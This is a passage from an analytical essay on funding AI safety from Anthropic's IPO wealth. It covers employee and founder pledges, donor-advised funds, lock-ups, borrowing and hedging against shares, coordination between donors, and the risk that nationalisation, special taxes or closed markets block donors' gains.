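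- **The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund**, about $80 billion. Anthropic put nearly 850 million shares, or 5 percent of the company, into this fund.
- **Matching shares from the company**, about $53 billion.
- **Staff pledges**, about $23 billion.

TechCrunch left out the founders' pledges and the shares of outside investors such as Tallinn. At $95 a share, the pledges would add about $128 billion, bringing the total to roughly $284 billion. That is close to the value of about a fifth of Anthropic's shares, the portion it says will go to public benefit.

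The figure is already out of date because it changes with the share price. The three parts total about 1.64 billion shares, worth $121 billion at the low point on 25 November and $207 billion at the close on 4 December.

The largest part, the Public Benefit Fund, is also the least certain to help AI safety. Its purpose is to increase the benefits of AI for humanity, and its first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. It may also make payments directly to groups of people. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned limited liability company, according to The New Indian Express's *From Carnegie to Claude*. The fund has no minimum payout, whereas a private foundation with $80 billion would have to pay out about $4 billion a year, two and a half times the estimated total funding for AI safety in 2026. The fund also has no duty to publish tax returns, though Anthropic has promised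 to report on its activities. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

Anthropic may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund once its valuation is more than 50 percent above the offer price, which means a share price of about $124.50. The shares closed at $126.00 on 4 December, although one day above the threshold may not be enough. At that closing price, the extra stake would be worth more than $40 billion. Part of Anthropic's charitable money therefore grows faster than its share price, which is what a mission hedger would want if Anthropic spent the money on safety in time.

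The staff money is more likely to reach safety groups. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of it will go to AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good. But the staff may have pledged less than their reputation suggests. If the 315 million shares released on the first day were a tenth of the staff's holdings, the staff own about 3.2 billion shares and have pledged less than 8 percent of them. Some employees may plan to give without having pledged.

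### Donor-advised funds

Much of the staff money will pass through donor-advised funds, which give employees an immediate tax deduction for the shares they donate. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, says that Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, who sells these accounts, expects people in AI to give faster than earlier generations of donors because they already see what AI is doing.

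Donor-advised funds can pay registered charities but not political candidates, and they are poorly suited to supporting a promising individual who has no organisation. US law sets no deadline for paying the money out, so an employee can fulfil a pledge, collect the match and give nothing to a working charity for ten years. Estimates that count pledged shares as safety funding should therefore be updated when the money leaves the fund.

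The restriction to charities matters most for political giving, which may lose the most value when it comes late. An early employee in California who sells shares to support a political committee has to pay tax on the gain, at rates of up to about 37 percent, so a share worth $100 may leave $63 for the committee. The same share could send $400 to charities through a matched pledge. To choose the committee, she would have to think political money was more than six times as effective as charitable money.

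### From pledge to first grant

For money that goes through the staff programme or the founders' pledges, the timeline looks roughly like this:

| Step | Staff member | Founder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the pledge | By 30 September 2026 | Before the listing |
| Can first sell or give a sizeable part | 19 November 2026 (10%) | By 17 May 2027 (29%) |
| Gets the next part | January to March 2027 (another 35%) | – |
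| Gets the rest | From about mid-July 2027, through a trading plan | By 18 November 2027 |
| Could make the first grants | December 2026 | June 2027 |

The table assumes that it takes a few weeks to move shares into a donor-advised fund, sell them and approve a grant. It also assumes that employees set up their first trading plans around the first-quarter results in May and then wait 60 days. Kramer expects the annual results in January, which would put the second release near the start of the range. The founders can already give away the cash from shares they sold in the listing. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one of them will soon donate to a savings programme for American children.

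An employee's first grant can therefore follow the pledge by two or three months, but most of the money takes more than nine months. The full access lag is longer because it starts when the share price rises. Outside investors paid $58.90 a share in late May 2026. Staff waited almost six months to sell the first tenth at that price or better, and will have waited eight to ten months to sell the next part and nearly 14 to sell the rest. The founders will have waited up to nearly 18 months to sell most of their shares.

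The early releases are worth more to a safety donor than their size suggests. Suppose the donor with $100 million holds staff shares, and their value rises tenfold on the day of the listing, one year before the decisive period ends. The first 10 percent gives the donor $100 million, which lasts two months at the limit of $50 million a month. The donor then has nothing to give for two months, until the second release allows another $100 million of grants before it is too late for them to take effect. The total is $200 million, half of it from the first tenth of the shares. Someone who could sell everything at once could give $300 million, and someone under an ordinary 180-day lock-up could give nothing in time.

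Funders with other wealth can start giving before the shares unlock, but donors whose only wealth is in locked shares can't pay what they pledge until then. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who founded Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to become available for such work. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it wanted to spend faster in response.

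## Can borrowing or options bring the money forward?

A holder who can't or doesn't want to sell shares may still be able to raise cash from them. A bank can shorten the access lag by lending against the shares, or by paying now for shares that the holder will hand over in two years. Call options cost money now and pay out only if a share price rises far enough by a set date, so they suit a donor who already has cash and wants a large gain to come early.

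### Margin loans

In a margin loan, the borrower offers shares as security. The borrower keeps the shares and any gain, pays interest, and must repay the loan whatever happens to the price. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the market value of the shares. If a falling price pushes the ratio above a limit, the lender makes a margin call, and the borrower has to add cash or more shares, often within days. Otherwise the lender sells the shares. The price fall that triggers the call is

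1 − (starting ratio / limit).

The Federal Reserve's Regulation T lets a US broker lend up to half the price of most shares that a customer buys. After that, the rules of FINRA, which regulates brokers, require the customer's stake to stay at or above a quarter of the shares' value, so the loan can't exceed 75 percent of that value. These rules don't cover every loan that pays for gifts, and lenders often set stricter terms.

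If a donor borrows $50 million against $100 million of listed shares on these terms, the margin call comes when the shares have fallen 33 percent, to $66.7 million.

AI shares can fall that far in a week. Anthropic's shares reached $115 on their first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, and touched $73.85 six days later, 36 percent lower. They closed that day at $82.79, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reported, still 28 percent below the high. Someone who had borrowed half the shares' value at the high would have faced a margin call from a lender that used the day's low, but not from one that used closing prices. The shares were at a record eight days later.

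Lenders therefore offer much less against one volatile stock. When Elon Musk arranged a loan in April 2022 to help buy Twitter, banks offered $12.5 billion against about $62.5 billion of Tesla shares. The loan was 20 percent of the shares' value, and Musk would have faced a margin call if that ratio had passed 35 percent. On the same terms, the donor with $100 million could borrow $20 million and would face a margin call after a 43 percent fall, which is how much chip companies lost in the autumn of 2026. Musk dropped the loan in May 2022, while Tesla's shares were falling, and found investors instead.

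Aubrey McClendon ran the gas company Chesapeake Energy. In October 2008 margin calls forced him to sell more than 30 million of its shares, almost his entire stake, at a fraction of their price that summer.

### What a loan costs

Interest on a loan is small compared with the loss from waiting, even at 10 percent a year. In 2025, one investor who compared Nvidia holdings bought with borrowed money to lab shares assumed a rate of 5.5 percent. At that rate, a $50 million debt grows to $55.7 million after two years. Given the schedule for the falling value of a dollar, a donor needs a return of 43 percent in the first year and 75 percent in the second to justify waiting.

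But selling shares also brings the money forward, and costs no interest. The next table compares three ways of using $100 million of shares to make grants in 2027 and 2029. A dollar does 40% as much good in 2029 as in 2027, and one unit in the table is the good that $1 million does in 2027. The table excludes tax and assumes that after a margin call the lender sells enough shares to recover the whole loan.

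| Share price | Hold everything until 2029 | Sell half in 2027 and give | Borrow $50 million in 2027 and give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triples without a big fall | 120 | 110 | 148 |
| Stays the same | 40 | 70 | 68 |
| Falls by a third in 2027, then climbs to triple its old price | 120 | 110 | 80 |
| Falls 60 percent and stays there | 16 | 58 | 54 |

Borrowing is the best choice only when the price rises without a big fall on the way. In the third row, the donor was right about AI and still ended up with a quarter of the shares. Selling half is never the worst choice when prices fall, and loses only 10 when they triple. So a donor who is free to sell and give doesn't gain much by borrowing, unless they are confident about how the price will move along the way as well as where it will end up.

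Tax can change this. Gifts of shares to charities escape capital gains tax, so borrowing saves nothing there, but it can help with political gifts. An early employee in California who owns $100 million of shares and is taxed at 37 percent has to sell almost $32 million of them to give $20 million to political groups. If she instead borrows the $20 million for two years and the shares triple, she can repay the loan and pay the tax by selling 12 percent of her shares rather than 32 percent. If the shares don't rise, she has to sell slightly more than 32 percent.

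Some donors borrow to buy more AI shares, which may enlarge a late payoff but doesn't make the money arrive earlier. The same investor estimated that someone who bought Nvidia shares in January 2021 with equal amounts of their own and borrowed money would have made about 40 times their stake by 2025. Someone who did this at the peak in November 2021 would have lost everything, because the shares fell by about two-thirds over the next 11 months.

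### Loans against private shares

Before a company lists, lenders can't easily sell its shares if the borrower defaults. Some accept the shares as collateral anyway, and often agree to take nothing beyond them if the price collapses. In exchange, they charge high interest and take part of any gain.

In an invented example, a holder with $50 million of private shares borrows $10 million for 18 months to give now. The lender charges 12 percent a year and takes 10 percent of any rise in the value of the shares. The holder owes $11.9 million if the share price stays flat and $56.9 million if it rises tenfold. Assume a dollar given later does 0.4 times as much good as a dollar given now, and count the good done by $1 million given now as one unit. The early gift then does 10 units of good, while the money used to repay the loan would have done 4.7 units if the price stayed flat and 22.7 if it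 rose tenfold. Borrowing therefore does more good than waiting if AI disappoints but less if it takes off, because the lender takes part of the gains that made the shares a mission hedge.

The company can block the loan altogether. Anthropic's February warning about unapproved sales (Anthropic, 2026) names forward contracts and pooled vehicles but not loans. But it also covers any interest in the stock, and pledging shares gives the lender one. A lender without the board's consent might therefore have no security. By May, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), Anthropic had named eight trading platforms in its warning, including Hiive and Forge. Two people can still sign a private contract that the company never hears about, but then the lender has to rely on the borrower's honesty.

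### Forwards and collars

A prepaid variable forward pays cash now for shares that the holder delivers later. The number of shares depends on the price at delivery. Suppose a donor has one million shares at $100 each, and a bank pays $80 million today. Two years later, the donor settles as follows:

- If the price is $90 or less, the donor delivers all the shares.
- Between $90 and $140, the donor delivers shares worth $90 million and keeps the rest.
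- Above $140, the donor delivers shares worth $90 million plus everything above $140 a share.

The $80 million is roughly what $90 million in two years is worth today at 5.5 percent, so the donor pays interest by receiving less up front. There are no margin calls. If the price falls to $50, the donor loses the shares but keeps the $80 million. If it rises to $1,000, the donor hands over shares worth $950 million and keeps the other $50 million worth.

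The donor swaps nearly all of a tenfold gain for early cash. This makes sense for someone who thinks safety money will soon lose its value. A mission hedger who does this almost gives up the hedge, because the bank gets most of the gain if AI moves fast.

A collar does the same thing without the cash. The holder buys a put option, which gives the right to sell the shares at a floor price, and pays for it by selling a call option, which gives someone else the right to buy them at a higher price. A bank will lend much more against shares with a floor, because the put limits how much value the collateral can lose. The best-known example is Mark Cuban, who received Yahoo shares when Yahoo bought his company Broadcast.com in 1999. He bought the right to sell them at $85 and sold the right to buy them at $205. Yahoo's shares had fallen below $10 by September 2001, but the collar preserved most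 of his fortune.

US tax law limits how much risk a holder can shed without owing tax. In 1995 members of the Lauder family borrowed Estée Lauder shares from relatives and sold them when the company went public. This gave them cash and removed their risk, but they claimed they hadn't sold their own shares. Congress responded in 1997 with the constructive sale rule, which taxes holders as if they had sold when a hedge removes almost all their chance of gain and loss. A collar with a wide gap between floor and cap usually avoids this, though the law doesn't define how wide the gap has to be.

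The Internal Revenue Service accepted in 2003 that a variable forward can also postpone tax. But courts treated the billionaire Philip Anschutz's forwards as immediate sales because he had also lent the shares to the bank. Even when the tax is postponed, it comes due when the shares are delivered. In the example above, a holder who paid almost nothing for the shares and faces a 37 percent rate would owe about $30 million, and might have no shares left by then. They would have to set aside part of the $80 million and could safely give away only about $53 million, less than the $63 million left after an ordinary sale.

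### What lock-ups forbid

Lock-ups usually rule out all of these tools. Cooley's sample wording bans pledging shares as well as selling them, which rules out margin loans. It also bans contracts to sell, which rules out forwards, and buying a right to sell or selling a right to buy, which rules out collars. The ban has some stated exceptions, but otherwise only the banks that ran the listing can waive it.

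Anthropic's holders signed lock-up agreements with the banks or similar "market standoff" agreements with the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the dates when they may transfer shares and mentions no exception for loans or hedges. An individual agreement could contain one, so holders should check their own. Even with an exception, a bank would hesitate to lend against shares it couldn't sell for months. The lock-up doesn't cover the 351 million non-voting shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside the listing, but those mostly went to business partners, not to safety donors.

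If an employee could borrow, the interest would be small. Someone who wants $10 million at the listing and expects to sell through a trading plan in mid-July 2027 would pay about $360,000 in interest over the eight months. But the loan would be dangerous, because a margin call must be met within a few days and a new trading plan can take two months or more to produce any cash. An employee whose other savings are small couldn't meet the call.

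Lenders may stay cautious after the lock-up ends. Gulf News reports that only about 6 percent of Anthropic's shares trade freely, so a bank selling a large block in a hurry would push down the price of its own collateral. On the day before Anthropic listed, eight of the ten largest US listings stood below their offer prices, with an average loss of 23 percent. Banks will also consider the roughly $900.9 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay over the coming years, mostly for computing, according to IBTimes UK.

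A holder whose Anthropic shares are locked up can still bet against something else, such as Nvidia. If Anthropic and chip shares fall together, as they did on 20 November, a short position in Nvidia (a bet that its price will fall) would offset part of the loss. But three days later Nvidia jumped on Huang's return while Anthropic kept falling, so a holder with this hedge would have lost on both.

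### Call options that expire too soon

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. The buyer can lose at most the price of the option.

Suppose a chip maker's shares, or a fund that tracks AI shares, cost $100 at the end of 2026. A donor spends $10 million on a million calls that have a strike price of $200 and expire at the end of 2028. Each call costs about $10 under the Black–Scholes formula, if the shares' volatility is 50 percent a year and the interest rate is 4 percent. The decisive period runs to the end of 2029, and grants take six months to have an effect, so the last useful grant goes out in mid-2029.

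| Share price | $10 million in shares | $10 million in calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 at the end of 2028 | $50 million | $300 million |
| $300 at the end of 2028 | $30 million | $100 million |
| $200 at the end of 2028 | $20 million | $0 |
| $100 until mid-2029, then $300 by the end of 2029 | $10 million in time | $0 |

In the last row, the price triples as the donor predicted, but a year later than in the second row. The shareholder sells in mid-2029, before the gain, and gives away the original $10 million. The call buyer has nothing to give. Giving the $10 million at the start would have done more good than either investment.

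A delay in the price rise can therefore make shares a better choice than calls. Suppose the donor sees a 20 percent chance that the price triples by the end of 2028, and otherwise expects it to stay flat. The calls are then worth $20 million on average and the shares $14 million. If half of that chance falls in late 2029 instead, the averages are $10 million for the calls and $12 million for the shares.

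Buying more time is expensive. A call with the same strike that lasts until the end of 2029 costs about $17, so a tripling returns six times the money instead of ten. The donor also pays for six extra months in which a gain would come too late. Calls cost more when investors are nervous, too. At a volatility of 70 percent, the two-year call costs about $21, and a tripling returns barely five times the money.

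Options make most sense for a donor who expects prices to jump within a year or two and would otherwise spend the cash later at roughly its present value. On the falling schedule, a dollar does 0.7 times as much good in 2028 as in 2027, so the calls would need an average return of 43 percent for the $10 million to match grants made in 2027. The donor's 20 percent chance of tripling is easily enough for that, but the 10 percent chance isn't.

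Lab staff who buy options on other companies also take a legal risk. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, an employee of the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading. He had learned that another company was about to buy Medivation and bought options on a similar drug company, whose shares then rose. An Anthropic researcher who buys Nvidia calls after seeing an unreleased model could face the same accusation, even if she never trades Anthropic's shares.

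### When a charity borrows

Charities pay no US tax on most investment gains, but they can owe tax on gains made with borrowed money. If a foundation buys $100 million of AI shares, half with a loan, and sells them at double the price, half of the $100 million gain counts as debt-financed, and the foundation owes $10.5 million at the 21 percent corporate rate. Borrowing against shares it already owns to pay for grants generally doesn't trigger this tax, because the loan didn't buy the shares.

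Private foundations also have to avoid investments that put their mission at risk. Treasury rules call for close scrutiny of buying on margin and buying puts and calls, but don't ban either. Trustees can owe penalties if they were careless, though, and many would rather not risk that by buying an option with an 80 percent chance of expiring worthless.

Large foundations have borrowed for grants without pledging shares. In June 2020 the Ford Foundation sold $1 billion of 30- and 50-year bonds so that it could give more during the pandemic without selling investments in a weak market. The bonds were backed by the foundation's general credit, so a fall in share prices couldn't trigger a margin call. Ford had a large, varied endowment and a top credit rating. A foundation that owned little besides AI shares would have to pay much higher interest and might not find buyers.

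### One donor gives now, another later

Donors can also bring funding forward by coordinating with each other, without a bank. If one donor has cash and another has locked shares, the first can fund groups now and the second can take over funding them in later years.

Suppose Ana has $20 million in cash. She plans to give $10 million in 2027 and hold back $10 million so that the groups she supports don't collapse in 2029. Ben has $50 million of locked lab shares and will give in 2029 in any case. If Ben promises $10 million to Ana's groups in 2029, Ana can give all $20 million in 2027. On the falling schedule, her second $10 million does 10 units of good instead of 4. Ben's total giving stays the same, though some of it goes to groups he might not have chosen.

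An employer's match makes this arrangement even better. An employee who borrowed cash and gave it away early would apparently lose Anthropic's match. If Ana gives the cash and Ben later gives shares under his pledge, the groups get both the early money and the matching shares. With the three-for-one match, Ben's $10 million becomes $40 million.

A direct loan from Ana to Ben is harder to arrange. Ben can't repay her from a donor-advised fund, and US law mostly bars private foundations from financial deals with their founders and the founders' families. One commenter in the 2025 debate about lab shares suggested a swap for a donor whose money was stuck in a donor-advised fund. A second donor would pay for the work that the fund couldn't support, and the fund would give the same amount to a charity that the second donor liked. Donors can't do this with campaign contributions, because US law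 forbids reimbursing another person's contribution. A binding swap could cause legal trouble even outside politics, because donors aren't allowed to benefit personally from their donor-advised fund's grants, so these deals depend on trust.

Donors also have to trust each other's judgment about which groups to fund. Whoever gives first helps decide which groups grow, hire and become well known. By 2029 Ben may conclude that Ana funded the wrong groups, or find that hers are the only ones large enough to use his money.

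Cases of this kind are rare in AI safety. The closest is probably Coefficient Giving's decision to spend faster on global health because it expects other donors' money to arrive, but nobody has promised to take over its grants. Since 2006, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation has gone further by selling bonds backed by governments' promises to give over many years. It passes the cash to Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries. Investors buy the bonds because the promises are legally binding. The pledges of Anthropic's founders are not legally binding, so a bank would have little reason to lend against them.

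If Ben's shares fall, the effect depends on how much he promised relative to what his shares are worth. A fall of 78 percent, like the Nasdaq's after 2000, would cut his $50 million to $11 million, which is $1 million more than he promised. If he had started with $20 million, he would have $4.4 million left, and Ana's groups would lose more than half the money they were counting on. They would probably have hired staff in 2027 because of her larger gift. To be able to keep a promise after a crash of that size, a donor with locked shares should promise at most 22 percent of the shares' current value.

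Ben could promise a number of shares instead of a sum of money. He could then always keep his word, but the groups would bear the full loss if the share price fell. Ana could keep a reserve in case he failed, but she would lose much of the benefit of giving early. If her own wealth were in AI shares, the reserve would shrink at the same time. Something like this happened in November 2022, when Coefficient Giving invited applications from people who had lost FTX money. It also paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future while it worked out how much money the field had left. Its main donors' Meta shares had fallen sharply that year. Ben should look for a partner whose fortune comes from something other than technology.

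## Could governments or closed markets block the payoff?

A donor whose AI shares rise sharply may still be unable to spend the gain. Holders know in advance when a lock-up will end, but they get no such notice of a government takeover or a closed stock exchange, which may be most likely when AI matters most.

A gain on paper can become unusable in four main ways. A government can take ownership of the company, take control but leave the owners their shares, or take much of the profit through a special tax or a cap. The markets and banks that turn shares into cash can also close. Compensation often takes years, and while an ordinary investor loses little if a fair price with interest arrives five years late, a safety donor may have missed the decisive period.

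### Nationalisation

When a government nationalises a company, the shareholders lose their shares. Democracies usually pay for the shares, but the price doesn't always include the latest gains.

Britain nationalised the Bank of England, the coal mines and the railways between 1946 and 1948 and paid the owners in government-backed stock. When it took over aircraft makers and shipbuilders in 1977, it paid what their shares had been worth in the six months to February 1974. On those terms, a donor whose AI shares rose tenfold in the three years before a takeover would get none of the rise. Some owners challenged the 1977 compensation at the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 1986. Shareholders in the bank Northern Rock got nothing when it was nationalised in 2008, because the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support.

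US law gives shareholders more protection. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, which can include company stock (Porcaro, 2026, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*). Courts normally award the market price on the day of the taking, so shareholders keep their existing gains.

Wartime controls can lower that price, however. In 1944 the War Department requisitioned a trader's pepper. The trader wanted 22 cents a pound, but in 1950 the Supreme Court allowed only 6.63 cents, the government's price ceiling. A lab might face the same problem if the government had already restricted its sales, although courts try to ignore a fall in value that the takeover itself caused.

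Payment can also be slow. The bankrupt railway Penn Central handed its lines to the government-created Conrail in April 1976 but didn't settle the price, about $2.1 billion, until almost five years later. But a quick cash payment at the market price would help some donors, because staff and founders with locked shares would get their money early.

Gold is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who holds an asset as a hedge. In April 1933 President Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand in most of their gold at the official price of $20.67 an ounce. In January 1934 the government raised that price to $35, so people who had obeyed missed a 69 percent gain.

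A president probably couldn't nationalise a lab without Congress. President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. If Congress had to pass a new law, holders of listed shares would have time to sell, though at a lower price, while staff under a lock-up would not.

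### Control without a change of owner

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct where scarce materials go and make companies put government orders first. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legality of such an order depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities helped both sides. An order to deliver an existing product first is close to the law's ordinary use, while an order to build a different model would be much harder to defend. Either order would have left Anthropic's owners with their shares.

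Investors can keep their shares through a government takeover and still lose the gain. The US government controlled the railways from December 1917 to March 1920 and paid the owners a yearly rent equal to their average earnings in the three years to June 1917. That would have satisfied an investor who feared a loss. For a mission hedger it would have been nearly as bad as confiscation, because rent based on past earnings leaves out the gains from a boom. Compensation for temporary control can also be tiny. After the government ran one company's coal mine for five months in 1943, the courts agreed that this was a taking and awarded the owner about $2,200.

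Shareholders did much worse in 2008, when the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two listed companies that supported the mortgage market. Fannie Mae's shares fell about 90 percent on the next trading day. In 2012 the government began taking nearly all of both companies' profits, and in 2021 the Supreme Court rejected the shareholders' claim that this exceeded the government's legal powers. Both companies were close to failure when the government stepped in, though, unlike a lab in the middle of a boom.

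Anthropic may be unusually easy for the government to control without buying the whole company. A trust elects a majority of the board through its Class T stock, and the founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters through a single Class F share. According to Anthropic, neither class has economic rights. Porcaro suggests that the government could seize only these shares and pay far less than the company's value of about $1.4 trillion. If a court decided that control was worth 2 percent of that value, for example, the government would owe $28 billion. That money would go to the trust and the founders' company, and the charities and staff who hold the other shares would have to sue for any compensation.

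Porcaro admits that judges might reject the idea and that engineers could leave. The effect on the share price would depend on the government's plans. A lab might lose little of its value if it kept its customers, but it could lose most of it if it had to reserve its best models for the military.

### Special taxes and profit caps

A special tax leaves shareholders free to sell, but at a lower price. Governments don't compensate anyone for taxes, and courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. A tax on the company affects even charities that hold its shares, because it lowers the share price for everyone.

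Suppose the tax on a lab's profits rises from 21 to 60 percent. The owners keep 40 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 79, so the shares should lose about half their value, and a tenfold gain becomes roughly fivefold. A tax on only the excess profit could hurt a hedger more. If profits rise tenfold and the government takes an extra 80 percent of profit above twice the old level, the owners' profits rise only 3.6-fold.

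Such taxes are common in wartime and during price booms. By 1944 the US taxed company profits above a normal level at up to 95 percent, although it limited the total tax to 80 percent of income and promised to refund part of it after the war. It also taxed windfall profits on crude oil from 1980 to 1988. In May 2022 Britain announced an extra 25 percent tax on oil and gas profits that took effect the same day, so shareholders had no time to sell.

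Companies and investors can also agree to give up part of the payoff. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. OpenAI's first outside investors accepted a cap on their returns of 100 times their investment, which OpenAI abolished in its 2025 restructuring.

Some people in the AI industry want higher taxes on it. Dario Amodei has proposed a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies, according to Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among its risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

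### Closed markets and frozen payments

When an exchange closes, everyone who needs to sell loses, and nobody pays compensation. The closures in this table mostly lasted weeks.

| Exchange | Closed | Reopened | First day back | Limits that remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 31 July 1914 | 12 December 1914 | Up about 4% | Minimum prices |
| New York | 4 March 1933 | 15 March 1933 | Up 15% | None on selling shares |
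| Athens | 29 June 2015 | 3 August 2015 | Down 16% | Limits on local buyers |
| Moscow | 28 February 2022 | 24 March 2022 | Up about 4% | Foreigners barred from selling |

The New York Stock Exchange closed in 1914 because Europeans were rushing to sell American securities to pay for the war. Some holders sold on the street nearby, where there were few buyers. Those who waited did very well, since the Dow Jones index rose more than 80 percent in 1915. But a donor whose funds were locked would have missed an October 1914 deadline. Today the Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days unless the president objects.

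In Russia, the market reopened to Russians after about four weeks but stayed closed to foreigners. Receipts for shares in Sberbank, the country's largest bank, fell to about one cent in London before the exchange suspended trading in them, and MSCI removed Russian shares from its indexes at a price of effectively zero. Foreign holders got no compensation, and years later most still couldn't take their money out. AI safety donors who hold US shares in US accounts have little reason to fear this. Those who own Asian chip shares have more, because a war over Taiwan could lead several governments to freeze trading and payments.

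Banks can close as well. In 2015, Greeks could withdraw only €60 a day. Selling shares early doesn't fully protect against a banking shutdown, because a donor who had already sold and a charity with a grant in its account would both be unable to use their money freely.

AI itself could cause markets or banks to close. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that people could misuse its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A large attack on banks or exchanges might make safety work look urgent while also preventing donors from funding it. But governments have strong reasons to reopen markets and banks quickly, so a closure would matter mostly in the last months of the decisive period.

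### How close this is for AI companies

The US government already owns stakes in companies in the AI supply chain. It took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and later bought into rare-earth and quantum-computing companies, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*. Intel's other shareholders kept their shares, which were worth about five times as much by mid-2026, and Trump said he should have asked for more.

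The proposals for labs go further. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders to make OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others transfer half their stock to a public fund, which would get voting shares and equal representation on their boards. If the government paid nothing, each holder's stake would be worth about half as much, and a tenfold gain would again become fivefold. Shareholders would surely sue, and they could cite a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that the government couldn't take part of raisin growers' crops without paying for it.

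Voluntary transfers are more likely to happen soon. Dolan relays a report that senior officials talked with Sam Altman and others about whether AI companies might give up shares, and Trump said he would look into it. By July 2026 OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to Chivers. That transfer would only reduce a tenfold gain to 9.5-fold, so a donor might welcome it if it made harsher measures less likely.

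Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers seizure unlikely in most democracies, but thinks nationalisation has already begun through equity stakes, procurement, subsidies and export controls. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for full nationalisation and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own. By contrast, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 that relies on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, and doesn't affect who owns the labs. Trump described it as self-policing, according to the Associated Press.

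Anthropic has faced the most direct government action. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk to national security. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. Nolan reports that a divided appeals court upheld the label in September and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

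The dispute did little visible harm to shareholders. Federal contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, and the price investors paid for its shares more than doubled between February and May.

The export order in June threatened far more of the business. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The department lifted the order at the end of the month. Although no government had taken shares in the company, the order had temporarily stopped it from selling its best products.

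Anthropic listed many such risks in its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of possible "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. Newsbeast's Greek article *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* adds investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in public contracts and visa decisions that affect staff. Porcaro thought the filing might have left out a government seizure of control. But Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the filing's political risks, so at most the filing left out the cheap seizure of the two controlling share classes.

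### Adding the risk to the break-even multiple

Blocked access lowers P, the chance in the break-even rule of getting the money out in time. If its probability is h each year, the chance of escaping it over T years is (1 − h)^T, so the smallest growth that justifies waiting rises from 1 / (V × P) to

1 / (V × P × (1 − h)^T).

The table applies this to the falling schedule, for a donor in 2027 who would be sure to sell in time if not blocked. It assumes that a blocked donor gets nothing useful.

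| Yearly chance of blocked access | Growth needed by 2028 | By 2029 | By 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold | 10-fold |
| 5% | 1.5-fold | 2.8-fold | 11.7-fold |
| 10% | 1.6-fold | 3.1-fold | 13.7-fold |
| 20% | 1.8-fold | 3.9-fold | 19.5-fold |

Nobody has good data for choosing h. Outright seizure of a listed US company without payment is so rare that an h of 1 percent a year looks high in ordinary times. A partial loss is more likely and costs investors less. A 30 percent chance that a tax or forced transfer halves the share price before the sale would raise the break-even multiple by only 18 percent.

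A donor should check what a growth estimate already includes. The 400-fold estimate from mid-2026 explicitly excludes expropriation, so the donor has to subtract that risk. An expected return derived from market prices already includes some of the risk, and subtracting that part again would count it twice. But prices won't reflect how much a delay would hurt a donor, because other investors hardly mind if full compensation arrives in 2032 and so don't demand a lower price for that risk.

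### When the risk is highest

The yearly probability of government intervention probably rises as AI becomes vital to governments, rather than staying constant. Few officials would have bothered to nationalise Anthropic in 2023. A lab close to building a decisive weapon would be a much more likely target, at the point when its shares are worth most and safety work is most urgent. The export order fits this pattern because it covered Anthropic's two most advanced models and left the older ones on sale. If the pattern holds, the government would take the gains in the futures the hedge is meant for.

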